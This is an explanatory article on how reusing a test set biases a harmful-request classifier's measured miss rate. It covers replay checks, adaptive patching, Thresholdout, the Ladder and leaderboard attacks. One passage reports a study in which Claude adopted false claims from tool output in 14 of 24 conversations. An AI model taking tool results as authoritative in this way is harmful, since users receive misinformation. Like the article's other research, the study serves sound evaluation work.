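| Share of requests the fault affects | Chance of escaping 300 requests | Chance of escaping 3,000 requests |
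|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | almost zero |
| 1% | 4.9% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5.0% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

The larger number is practical because comparing two outputs doesn't require anyone to judge whether a request is harmful. Engineers can run both versions on thousands of ordinary, unlabelled requests, which would also reveal differences on harmless ones. The percentages then apply to that traffic as a whole. Engineers can also add awkward inputs, such as empty or very long messages. These increase the chance of finding a fault, but the formula doesn't cover them because they are not a random sample.

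If the engineers keep fixing the production code until all 300 outputs match, the final match was bound to happen and the 1% limit no longer holds. To establish it, they need other requests, which again don't need labels.

None of this confirms the miss rate, and Shoeibi and Yousefi's results illustrate the difference. Their two pipelines agreed almost perfectly on the validation data, where the simple comparison model had an average R² of 0.881 for one dataset, meaning it accounted for 88.1% of the variation it was supposed to predict. On the test data from the same dataset, this fell to 0.765. The parity check could not have detected this drop because it never used the test data.

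### Why a failure can matter more than a pass

If the production version passes, the company can apply the earlier claim to it, and the upper limit on the miss rate stays at 3.9%.

A later recomputation from Nguyen's released results matched the original reports but did not strengthen any of their claims. Nguyen had tested three proposed improvements to the coding agent, each against a rule fixed in advance. The recomputation covered 104 quantities behind these decisions, and all of them agreed with the reports. It also confirmed that the first two tests had the same p-value to four decimal places, 0.6034, because two different sets of results happened to produce it, rather than because of a copying error. Nobody ran the agent again for this check, so it added no new evidence about the improvements. The third improvement had a p-value of 0.0405 when the rule required 0.025 or less, and repeating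 the calculation on the same results would not change that.

A failed replay can have a larger effect, because it may show that an assumption behind the 3.9% limit is false. If the fault is in the port, the limit still holds for the researchers' version but does not carry over to the production version. If the fault is in the original test, the limit is wrong. Suppose the production version misses 11 requests instead of 6, and the engineers discover that the researchers' version had timed out on the 5 extra requests and that the researchers' script had counted each time-out as a flag. The original result should have been 11 misses in 300, which gives an upper limit of about 6%, so the classifier never met the 5% requirement for the first stage.

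A replay sometimes fails because of a fault in the check rather than in the original run. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 handles false claims. In a run separate from the three main studies, Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the claims, and it answered correctly in all 144 conversations. An attempt to replay that run from its source files then failed because Windows marks the end of a line with different characters from those in the stored copies of the files. Bronder recalculated the scores from the saved responses, without contacting the model again, and they were unchanged. Bronder could establish that the failure was harmless only by tracing its cause and going back to the raw responses.

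Recalculating scores in this way checks how the researcher scored the old responses, but it does not show how the model will respond next time. In the first of Bronder's main studies, Claude adopted a false claim from a tool's output in 14 of 24 conversations. Rescoring those responses would have given 14 again, but in a fresh run four days later Claude did so in 7 of 24.

After a failure, engineers can correct a broken port so that it behaves like the tested version. If they instead change the classifier to catch the requests it missed, that would bias its score on those same requests.

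### How to report the two claims

The simplest safeguard is to give each claim its own sentence and its own evidence. Shoeibi and Yousefi listed the claims they would and would not allow. They allowed the statement that their two pipelines agreed to machine precision, but ruled out any claim that the model was ready for production or clinical use. Bronder used a table to show what each result does and does not support.

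The company could write this about the implementation:

- "We ran the production version on the 300 stored requests. It gave the same flag as the researchers' version on every request, and no score differed by more than 0.00001, the tolerance we had set beforehand."

And this about the miss rate:

- "Our estimate of the miss rate comes from one random sample of 300 harmful requests. The classifier missed 6, so the 95% upper limit is 3.9%. Running the production version on the same requests did not lower this limit."

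A correct summary for managers or the public would read, "In a test on 300 harmful requests, the classifier missed 2.0%, with a 95% upper limit of 3.9%, and the production version gave identical results on the same requests." A summary that read, "Two rounds of testing on 600 harmful requests confirmed a miss rate of 2%," would count every request twice and present a successful port as evidence about new requests. It would also leave out the upper limit, which is still too high for wider release.

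## How does knowing the first result bias the next one?

The classifier missed 6 of 300 requests, and everyone on the project knows that one fewer miss would allow wider release. Suppose the engineers read the six missed requests and find one that asks about an explosive by a slang name the classifier doesn't recognise. They add a rule that flags the name and run the same 300 requests again. The classifier now misses 5, and the formula gives an upper limit just under 3.5%.

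The engineers acted honestly, and the classifier is slightly better. But if one harmful request in 10,000 uses that name, the true miss rate has fallen by at most 0.01 percentage points, while the measured rate has fallen by 0.33. This is adaptive reuse, which means using a set again after its earlier results have influenced what the team tests next.

### Why the confidence limit fails

The 95% guarantee applies only to a classifier that nobody chose or changed in response to the sample. Engineers who have seen the results build the next version around that sample, including features of it that arose by chance.

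In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe an analysis as a chain of steps, each of which takes in the data and the outputs of earlier steps. The usual guarantee for a step assumes that the earlier outputs were fixed before the sample was drawn. In a repair loop, the earlier outputs come from that sample, so the system is no longer independent of the data.

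We can calculate the damage from patching. Suppose the classifier's true miss rate is 3.5%, so it should fail the test, and each patch catches one missed request from the set and almost nothing else.

| Missed requests the engineers can patch | Most misses the unpatched version can have and still pass | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 6 | 9.8% |
| 2 | 7 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 | 27% |
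| 5 | 10 | 52% |

If the engineers patch every miss, the classifier is certain to pass, however bad it is on other requests.

The limit can fail even if nobody reads the requests. Suppose an engineer sees only the number of misses, makes small changes at random, keeps each one that lowers the number and undoes the rest. Some of the surviving changes will be ones that happen to suit these 300 requests. Dwork and colleagues list several ordinary ways this happens, including using the held-out set to choose settings or to decide when to stop training.

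If the company had chosen ten versions before testing and reported the best, a statistician could correct for that selection by holding each version to a stricter standard. This is harder in a repair loop, because the engineers design the second version after seeing how the first one did.

### Repairs that restore and repairs that improve

The loop usually starts as ordinary engineering. Suppose the production version misses 9 requests where the researchers' version missed 6. The engineers look at the three extra misses, find that the production code cuts long requests short, and fix the bug. The two versions still give different results on one request, so the engineers trace that fault too, and continue until the versions agree.

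The 3.9% limit still holds after these repairs, however many reruns they take, as long as the production version ends up behaving exactly like the researchers' version. The researchers froze their version before anyone read the results on the 300 requests, so those results could affect how quickly the engineers matched its behaviour but not the behaviour itself. The engineers still have to check that the two versions agree on other requests.

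A repair meant to improve the score has no such fixed target. The specification doesn't mention slang for explosives, so the engineers have to invent a rule, guided by the requests they have just read. Even a good rule will tend to score better on those requests than on others. Suppose three of the six misses put the harmful part in quotation marks, and the engineers train the classifier to catch such requests. The measured rate falls by a percentage point. But they noticed the pattern because it turned up three times in this sample, and they would have overlooked an equally common pattern that didn't. So the patterns they repair are, on average, less common in real traffic than in the test.

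The same edit can restore the specified behaviour or change the system. Lowering the production threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 restores the specified behaviour if the researchers froze the classifier at 0.5, but changes the system if they froze it at 0.6. They can tell which they did only if they recorded the specification before the test.

Changing a threshold is also less risky than adding rules. Suppose the engineers don't change the classifier's scores and only lower the threshold until 5 misses remain. The limit just under 3.5% is still valid. The true miss rate can exceed 3.5% only if 5 or fewer of the 300 requests come from the lowest-scoring 3.5% of harmful traffic, and the chance of that is the same 4.8% as before. The engineers cannot use a single threshold to pick out particular requests, because lowering it far enough to catch one also catches every request with a higher score. Dwork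 and colleagues mention the general principle that if a sample is large enough to give a guarantee for every member of a limited class of options, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses among them adaptively.

With a lower threshold, the classifier will flag more harmless requests, and the company can't measure this increase because its set contains no harmless requests. The exception no longer applies if the engineers change the scores as well as the threshold, or if they set a separate threshold for each type of harm.

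### Stopping when the number looks good

Even correcting a genuine error can bias the result, depending on where the team looks for errors. Suppose the scoring script recorded 7 misses and 293 flags, but two of the recorded misses were really flags and two of the recorded flags were really misses. The engineers review the 7 recorded misses, find the two errors, and correct the total to 5. They have no reason to check the recorded flags, which look good, so the other two errors remain. Each correction is right, but the classifier really missed 7, which gives an upper limit of about 4.3%.

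A team that looks for faults everywhere can still bias the result by stopping when the total suits it. Suppose the recorded total is 6 misses and the test software contains ten more faults, each equally likely to add or remove one miss when corrected. If the engineers correct all ten before looking at the total, the chance that it is 5 or lower is about 38%. If they correct the same faults equally well but look after each correction and stop as soon as the total reaches 5, the chance is about 75%.

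A team can avoid this by deciding, before it sees the effect on the score, what it will check and when it will stop searching. It also needs to check successes as carefully as failures.

### How much a few answers can give away

Dwork and colleagues give an upper bound on this bias, based on how much information the earlier results contained. Suppose a team learns only whether each version passed or failed. After *k* results there are at most 2^*k* possible histories, such as "fail, fail, pass". If nothing else about the set influences the team, each history leads to one choice of what to test next, so there are at most 2^*k* versions the team could test next.

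Let *b* be the largest chance that an unsafe version, fixed in advance, would pass by luck. The chance that at least one of several versions would pass by luck is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so

$$P(\text{false pass after }k\text{ answers})\le 2^k b$$

This is called a description-length bound because *k* is the number of binary digits needed to write down the answers. If *b* is 0.1%, the false-pass probability after five answers is at most 3.2%. After ten answers, the bound is 102.4%, which is above 100% and so no longer limits the probability. The bound requires no assumption about the population the cases come from.

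The company can also use the bound in reverse, to make the last test strict enough to account for the earlier answers. To keep the overall chance of a false pass on the 3.5% requirement at or below 5%, it would have to apply these limits to the 300 requests.

| Pass/fail answers the team already has | Misses it can allow in the next test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |
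| 8 | 0 |
| 12 | Even 0 misses would not be enough |

Statisticians have less wasteful ways to adjust the standard, including those compared in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022).

Engineers usually learn much more than pass or fail. If they see the number of misses, there are 301 possible results, from 0 to 300, so the bound multiplies *b* by 301. A false-pass probability of 0.1% could then grow to 30% after one result, and a second result would leave no guarantee. If they see which requests the classifier missed, there are about 960 billion possible lists of 6 misses out of 300 requests, so the bound is useless after they read the list once.

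The bound describes the worst case, and the real risk is often much lower. Suppose the team stops at its first pass and learns nothing about the set except whether each version passed. It then runs another test only if every earlier version failed, so the sequence of versions was fixed in advance, even if nobody wrote it down. Over six versions, the chance of a false pass is at most 6 × 0.1%, or 0.6%, compared with the 3.2% that the general bound allows after five answers.

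### High scores from random labels

Dwork and colleagues used synthetic data to show how large this bias can be. Each case had 10,000 attributes and a random label unrelated to any of them, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a held-out set of 10,000 cases. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes had a reported accuracy of over 63% on the same held-out set.

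A rough calculation shows where the 63% comes from. Over 10,000 cases, an unrelated attribute typically has a chance correlation with the label of about 0.01, positive or negative. If the analyst keeps only the attributes whose correlation is larger than this in both sets and has the same sign, about 5% of the 10,000 attributes, or roughly 500, will qualify by luck. Their correlations on the held-out set will average about 0.015 in size.

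Each attribute is almost useless alone, but the classifier adds up all 500. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the small correlations shift the sum by about 7.6 toward the right answer, while the sum's standard deviation is √500, or about 22.4. If the sum follows a bell curve, this shift of about 0.34 standard deviations puts it on the correct side about 63% of the time. On new cases the shift disappears and accuracy returns to 50%.

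The experiment follows one by Freedman from 1983. He selected variables that looked statistically significant and then fitted a regression to them using the same data, which produced apparently significant relationships where none existed.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have studied the same problem in medical devices. Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) explain in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* that a company that updates a diagnostic algorithm after release would ideally test every update on new patients. But good medical test sets are hard and expensive to collect, so manufacturers want to reuse them, according to FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*.

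In 2021, Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues published simulations of what happens when developers reuse a test set. The code is in *ThresholdoutAUC*, a repository from the FDA's Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability. Each simulation trains five types of classifier, from logistic regression to random forests, through 30 rounds of changes. After each round, it tests the candidates on the same fixed set and selects the best. The simulations measure performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

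According to the FDA, the AUC on the test set became substantially higher than the true value as the rounds went on. The Thresholdout method, which limits what the developer learns from each test, reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain. Gossmann, quoted by Borfitz (2019) in *Working Out The Riddles Of Adaptive Machine Learning*, explained the inflation: "The classifier learns the effect of local noise in the test data."

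The simulations show that a fairly ordinary procedure can produce the bias. They are less useful for judging how common the bias is, because their designers chose a small test set and selected the winner on it 30 times. Judging that requires evidence from real developers.

### Why public benchmarks have held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused some public test sets for years, and this has distorted the scores less than the theory might suggest. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by imitating the way the original sets were made. Existing models did worse on the new images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives the drops in accuracy as 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, but attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images.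 The models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, whereas some of the apparent progress should have vanished if researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test sets.

Competitions give a cleaner comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also from 2019, examined more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Competitors repeatedly tested their entries on a held-out set that determined a public ranking, while a separate set, used only once, determined the final ranking. The comparison showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. But competitors knew that another set would decide the outcome, which gave them a reason not to tune their entries too closely to the public score.

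One explanation is that successive models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the company tests ten classifiers, each with a true miss rate of 3.5%. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. If they all miss the same requests, the chance is still 4.8%, the same as for a single classifier, because all ten pass or fail together. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Mania and colleagues, which found that models trained on the same benchmark make highly similar predictions.

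Fregonara and colleagues also measured the effect directly, by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer picks before training. They compared the test score of the model that did best on a separate validation set with that of the model that did best on the test set itself. The table gives results for three of the benchmarks, with eight types of model on each.

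| Benchmark | Extra accuracy from choosing on the test set (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs with no extra accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 13% |

The effect was real on every benchmark but usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Often there was no gain, because the same settings scored best on both sets. Both methods ranked the eight model types identically on the two image benchmarks, and on MRPC only one neighbouring pair swapped places.

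The researchers then tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images of the same kind. The models chosen on the test set did no better than those chosen on the validation set, within the variation between runs, which suggests that the extra accuracy had been luck. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that developers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they say so.

### What carries over to 300 harmful requests

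That advice is reasonable for someone who wants to know which of several models is best, provided all of them were tuned in the same way. A company that had repaired its own classifier on the 300 requests could not fairly compare it with a rival classifier that had never been adjusted to them. And the company's main question is whether the miss rate is below 3.5%, which depends on the score itself. A bias that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but it can make an unsafe classifier appear to meet that limit.

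In Fregonara and colleagues' results, the average gain was about half the standard deviation between runs on the image benchmarks and 0.7 to 1.0 times that standard deviation on the language tasks. The company's measured rate has a standard error of 0.81 percentage points, so a bias of half to one standard error would equal about 1.2 to 2.4 requests out of 300. The comparison is rough because the variation between runs also includes differences in training, but one request was enough to decide whether the classifier passed.

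Small evaluation sets are generally more vulnerable to this bias. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so at the same miss rate it is almost six times as large with 300 cases as with 10,000. Luck therefore has more influence on which version a developer selects, and because misses are rare, a single patch can change the result.

Random search picks each group of settings without using earlier results, and Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods which learn from those results could overfit more. They also measured one search at a time, whereas a staged programme may accumulate changes over many rounds.

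A team that reads individual failures goes further than any of these methods, because it can build the answers to particular test cases into the system. As an extreme check, Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test data, and every type of model reached at least 98.9% accuracy. Writing a rule for one missed request does the same thing on a small scale. Similarity between successive versions does not prevent this, because the engineers made the changes specifically to fix the known misses.

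If the company only chose between a few similar versions without looking at individual requests, the evidence from public benchmarks suggests that the bias would probably be small, though perhaps still large enough to matter for a result so close to the limit. But if the engineers read the six misses and wrote a rule for one of them, the drop from 6 to 5 is no evidence that the classifier now meets the 3.5% requirement. They would need to test the rule on requests they hadn't read.

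## Can a used set be protected so that it stays valid?

The engineers biased the second test by reading the requests that the classifier had missed. A separate team could instead have kept the 300 requests to itself, tested each version on them and told the engineers only "pass" or "fail". The engineers would then have learned very little about the requests, and a statistician could have calculated how much stricter the later tests needed to be.

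Researchers have developed several methods for keeping a used set valid. In each, a gatekeeper (a person or a program) holds the set and answers questions about it, limiting what each answer reveals and counting the answers. After a certain number of answers the set is exhausted, meaning further answers would carry no guarantee.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for an analyst who can explore the training data freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program. The analyst asks the program for an average, such as the miss rate of a new version. Before the first question, someone sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget.

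1. It adds random noise to the threshold.
2. When a question arrives, it checks the budget and refuses to answer if nothing is left.
3. Otherwise, it calculates the average on the training data and the average on the held-out set.
4. It compares the gap between the two averages with the noisy threshold, to which it adds a little more noise for this question.
5. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average.
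6. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out average plus some noise, takes one unit from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. One version misses 2% of harmful requests in the training data and 3% in the held-out set. The gap is below the threshold, so the analyst receives the training figure, 2%, and learns only that the two averages are close. Another version has memorised the training data and misses no harmful requests there, but misses 7% in the held-out set. This gap is above the threshold, so the analyst receives a figure near 7%, and the budget falls by one.

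The noise stops an analyst from working out the held-out average precisely by making tiny changes to a version until the answer switches from one kind to the other. It also ensures that replacing any one held-out case hardly changes the probability of any answer. Computer scientists first developed this property, called differential privacy, to protect people whose records are in a database. It also prevents overfitting, because an analyst who can't detect the effect of individual cases can't fit a system to chance features of the sample.

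The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the true average until the budget runs out. Only questions that reveal a large gap use up the budget, so an analyst who rarely overfits to the training data can ask a very large number of questions.

The proof's guarantee requires far more data than most testers have. For ten questions, an error of 0.02, a failure probability of 0.05 and a budget of one, its constants imply about 26 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these values for direct use. In their experiment with random labels, they used much looser settings and 10,000 held-out cases, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting. For sets of realistic size, the support for Thresholdout therefore comes more from experiments than from the proof. The 4-point threshold from that experiment would be too coarse for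 the company, which has to distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 3.5%.

### Yes-or-no answers

SparseValidate, also by Dwork and colleagues, accepts any yes-or-no question about the held-out set, such as whether the miss rate there is more than 3 points higher than on the training data. It limits both the total number of questions and the number of "yes" answers, and the set is exhausted when either limit is reached.

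Limiting the number of "yes" answers greatly reduces what the analyst can learn. There are 2⁹⁹ possible sequences of 99 unrestricted answers, but only about 5,000 with at most two "yes" answers. By the description-length argument, the hundredth question is then at most about 5,000 times as likely to get a "yes" by luck as a question fixed in advance. A big enough held-out set can make the original chance so tiny that it stays small even when multiplied by 5,000. However, the analyst has to choose questions for which "yes" is rare, and receives no corrected estimate of the miss rate after a "yes".

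Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, turned this around for researchers who expect most of their ideas to fail. The researcher proposes a hypothesis and learns only whether it passed a test on the held-out set, without a score or a p-value. The researcher stops after *k* confirmations or *s* tests, whichever comes first. If each false hypothesis, fixed in advance, would have a chance of at most *p* of passing, then

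$$P(\text{any false confirmation})\le s^k p$$

When *k* = 1, the sequence of hypotheses is in effect fixed in advance, so the limit is *sp*, as it was for the team that stopped at its first pass.

The company could use this method to test up to ten versions and stop at the first pass. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%, it would have to limit each version's chance of a false pass to 0.5%. A version could then miss at most 2 of 300 requests and still pass. A filter with a true miss rate of 2% would pass only about 6% of the time, so the test would be valid but would reject most good filters.

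The company can't learn the miss rate from a pass. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest using another held-out set when researchers want to publish a p-value for a confirmed hypothesis. The company could likewise use another set to estimate the miss rate of a version that passes. Nakkiran and Błasiok also suggest that journals could hold the data and answer each submitted hypothesis with a single "true" or "false", so researchers would never handle the set.

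### The Ladder

Competition organisers have to publish scores, so they need more than yes-or-no answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that changes only after a clear improvement. The organiser chooses a step, such as one percentage point. If a new entry beats the participant's best published score by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it keeps showing the old one. The company's drop from 6 misses to 5 would not have changed its published score on such a leaderboard.

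The guarantee covers only the best true score so far. A participant whose new entry falls short never finds out by how much. In return, the organiser doesn't have to limit the number of entries. With a one-point step a score can improve only about a hundred times, however often the participant tries, so the leaderboard can reveal only a limited amount about the set. For *k* entries and *n* cases, the error is at most of the order of

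$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of entries appears only inside the logarithm. On an ordinary leaderboard that publishes every score, the error can grow with the square root of *k*.

The Ladder suits long competitions better than short series of safety tests. For a total error of 0.02 and a step of 0.01, Blum and Hardt's bound requires roughly 4 million cases for ten entries and only about 10 million for a million entries. Like Thresholdout, the Ladder did better in practice than its proof guarantees. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard, the Ladder's scores became only slightly biased, while the ordinary leaderboard quickly became less accurate. They also replayed the entries from a real Kaggle competition, and the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

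All of this assumes the organiser knows who receives the answers. A participant with several accounts can combine what each one learns. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases the Ladder needs then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company would have the same problem if several teams tested on one set and compared their results while the gatekeeper counted each team separately.

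### How many cases reuse requires

Suppose the company wants to measure ten successive versions to within 0.02, or two percentage points, with at most a 5% chance that any of the ten measurements is further off. If it fixes all ten versions in advance, it can test them on a single set of size

$$n=\frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where *T* is the number of versions, *ε* the error and *δ* the failure probability. This comes to about 7,500 cases. The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, together with a union bound, which adds up the chances of failure for all the versions. If the company draws a new set for every version, it needs ten times as many cases, or about 75,000.

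If the company reuses one set and reveals only pass or fail, each history of answers can again lead to a different version. Over ten versions that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possibilities, and the union bound has to cover every one, including those the engineers never build. Rounding 1,023 up to 2¹⁰ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(2\cdot 2^{T}/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

or about 13,300 cases. Reuse therefore costs less than twice as much as fixing all the versions in advance, and less than a fifth as much as drawing new sets.

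The middle column of this table uses the general formula. The last column uses exact binomial probabilities to give the number of harmful requests the company needs. With that number, the overall chance of a false pass on the 3.5% requirement stays at 5%, and a version with a true miss rate of 2% has an 80% chance of passing.

| How the company tests ten versions | Cases by the general formula | Harmful requests for the 3.5% requirement |
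|---|---|---|
| One set, all versions fixed in advance | 7,500 | 1,450 |
| One set, pass/fail answers, stop at the first pass | 7,500 | 1,450 |
| One set, pass/fail answer after every version | 13,300 | 2,800 |
| A new set for every version | 75,000 | 14,500 |
| One set, exact number of misses after every version | 138,000 | 26,000 |

The numbers in the last column are smaller because misses are rare. The general formula has to work for any rate, including rates near 50%, where sampling noise is greatest.

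By this bound, revealing the exact number of misses would require more cases than ten new sets combined, though cleverer methods might need fewer.

The company's 300 requests are far too few for any of these plans. Even a single test would need about 800 to give a filter with a 2% miss rate an 80% chance of passing. If the company used the 300 to test ten versions and reported pass or fail after each, only a version with no misses could pass. A filter with a 2% miss rate would do so in about one test out of 430.

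### Software that counts the uses

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this reasoning into a tool for software teams. One team supplies the test set and specifies the condition a new model must meet, the error the team will accept, and the number of versions it expects. The program calculates how many test cases the team needs. Developers then submit models and receive a pass or a fail. When they reach the planned number of versions, the program alerts the team that it needs a new set, and the team can give the old one to the developers as tuning data.

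The tool can also send the results to someone the developers have no contact with, and then the smaller, non-adaptive sample is enough. In a third mode, the developers see each failure, but the tool requires a new set as soon as a model passes. This mode needs no more cases than the non-adaptive one, for the same reason as the Generic Holdout with one confirmation, but the set may have to be replaced before all the planned versions have been tested.

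For the ten versions above, Renggli and colleagues' basic formula gives about 12,400 cases, slightly below 13,300, because it guards against error in only one direction. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) has a formula that gives about 14,100 when there are two possible answers. It also counts the versions that developers might build after the last answer, which the company would never test on this set. All three figures come from the same argument and differ only in which errors and versions they count.

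Hubis and colleagues' own tool gives more detailed answers by showing developers which of several bands contains the gap between their tuning score and their test score. For ten versions, an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.01, it needs 108,000 cases with five bands. Using a new set for each version would take 380,000 cases in total, while 38,000 would be enough if all the versions were fixed in advance. If the tool shows only the worst band so far, it needs only 66,000 cases, because the reading can move in only one direction.

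Whether a team can label this many cases depends on how long each one takes. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical for 32 versions, since two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds each. Deciding whether a request is harmful may take an expert much longer. Their tool can reduce the number of labels when a team wants to know whether a new model beats the old one, because only the cases on which the two disagree need labels. If the models disagree on no more than 10% of cases, about 2,200 labels per version are enough to measure the improvement to within one percentage point. This doesn't help a company that wants to know the miss rate itself, which also depends on the harmful requests that both versions miss.

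The guarantees also hold only if the developers' choices depend on the test set solely through the official answers. Hubis and colleagues therefore encrypt the set, let only the labellers read it, and assume that labellers and developers don't discuss it privately. If a labeller told an engineer about the explosive with the slang name, the program's count would be wrong, and its records wouldn't show why.

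### Testing a series of updates

The union bound gives equal weight to all 1,023 possible versions, although most will never exist. Feng and colleagues, in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, looked for less wasteful tests, with medical devices in mind. A manufacturer proposes a series of updates to an algorithm and tests each on the same data. The manufacturer may release an update if the test rejects the null hypothesis that the update is unacceptable, for example because it makes at least as many errors as the original. The manufacturer learns only whether each update was approved, and the procedure limits the chance of approving even one unacceptable update, usually to 5%.

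The simplest way to divide this 5% error budget is to give every possible test an equal share. With ten updates, each test would get about 0.005%, so only a very large improvement could pass. Feng and colleagues let the manufacturer give larger shares to the tests it expects to run. When an update passes, they also move its share to later tests.

Recycling part of the error budget after an approval still keeps the chance of wrongly approving at least one update within 5%. If the approved update was acceptable, the procedure has made no error and still has that part of the budget. If it was unacceptable, an error has already occurred, and later errors don't change whether there was at least one. A manufacturer confident of every update could use the full 5% on the first test and carry it forward after each approval, but one failure would leave nothing for the remaining updates. A less confident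 manufacturer can keep back part of the budget for the tests that would follow a failure.

Successive updates are often similar, so adding up their separate chances of a false pass counts much of the same risk several times. Two further procedures take this similarity into account. The first groups the updates tested in a run of failures after an approval and uses the measured correlation between their results to set a less strict standard. In the second, the manufacturer writes down in advance a series of updates planned without any test results. The closer the real updates are to the planned ones, the less the procedure has to allow for adaptation.

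In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the new procedures kept false approvals under control and approved substantially more beneficial updates than earlier methods. They also work with the modest test sets common in medicine. But a manufacturer has to choose the initial shares before it sees any results. If it changes them afterwards to favour a promising update, the 5% limit no longer holds.

### Why many criteria make a set harder to protect

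Blum and Hardt's work suggests one reason public benchmarks have stayed so reliable. If researchers react only to clear improvements over the best previous score, they behave as if they were using the Ladder, even when the leaderboard shows them more than the Ladder would. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) found a limit to this explanation. It works when everyone agrees on what "best" means, but many benchmarks now score models on several criteria, which users weigh differently.

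Suppose a filter has an error rate of 0.1 on one type of request and 0.9 on another. A second filter has an error rate of 0.4 on both, so it is worse on the first type but better on average. A third has error rates of 0.9 and 0.1, so it is the best for anyone who cares only about the second type. Each filter sets a record under some weighting, so a leaderboard that announces records would reveal something about the test set with each one. With more criteria, the number of possible records can grow exponentially.

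Allouah and Duchi calculated how large a test set has to be, in the worst case, to track the best score among *k* submissions under every weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to log *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*, it grows in proportion to √*k*. When *k* rises from 10,000 to a million, log *k* grows by half and √*k* grows tenfold. The √*k* requirement applies even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner and gives no scores. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the requirement doesn't apply until the number of criteria is of the order of *k*.

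They then attacked four collections of tests for language models. For each, they chose two models and built thousands of "routers", simple programs that use a random rule to decide which model answers each prompt. They submitted the routers to a simulated leaderboard, kept those that seemed to do well, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. That router was a false winner if it ranked first on the reused cases but not on a held-out portion.

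The leaderboard gave either scalar or Pareto feedback. Scalar feedback showed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Pareto feedback showed a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner.

| Collection of tests | Pareto feedback | Scalar feedback |
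|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out cases in any trial, so every apparent win was false. Requiring a larger improvement before releasing a result made the attack less effective. With a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 66.8% for Pareto feedback and 8.4% for scalar feedback. But larger margins can also hide real improvements.

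The attackers made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, solely to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. A company that tests ten versions of a filter in good faith is in a very different position, but safety teams commonly want separate miss rates for weapons, fraud and self-harm, in several languages, along with the false-alarm rate. These extra figures each give the engineers another way to fit the filter to the set, and a calculation that allows for only one pass/fail answer per version would not cover them.

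### A protected set is still one sample

Suppose the company collects 2,800 new harmful requests, keeps them from the engineers and tells the engineers only whether each version passed. Versions 4 and 7 pass. The company can rely on both results, because the chance that any of its ten versions wrongly passes is at most 5%, even though the engineers built version 7 after learning which of the first six had passed.

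But version 7's pass is not independent confirmation of version 4's, because both versions were tested on the same 2,800 requests, just as the company's classifier and its rival were tested on the same 300. The gatekeeper prevents the engineers from exploiting chance features of the sample, but those features still affect the result of every version they submit.

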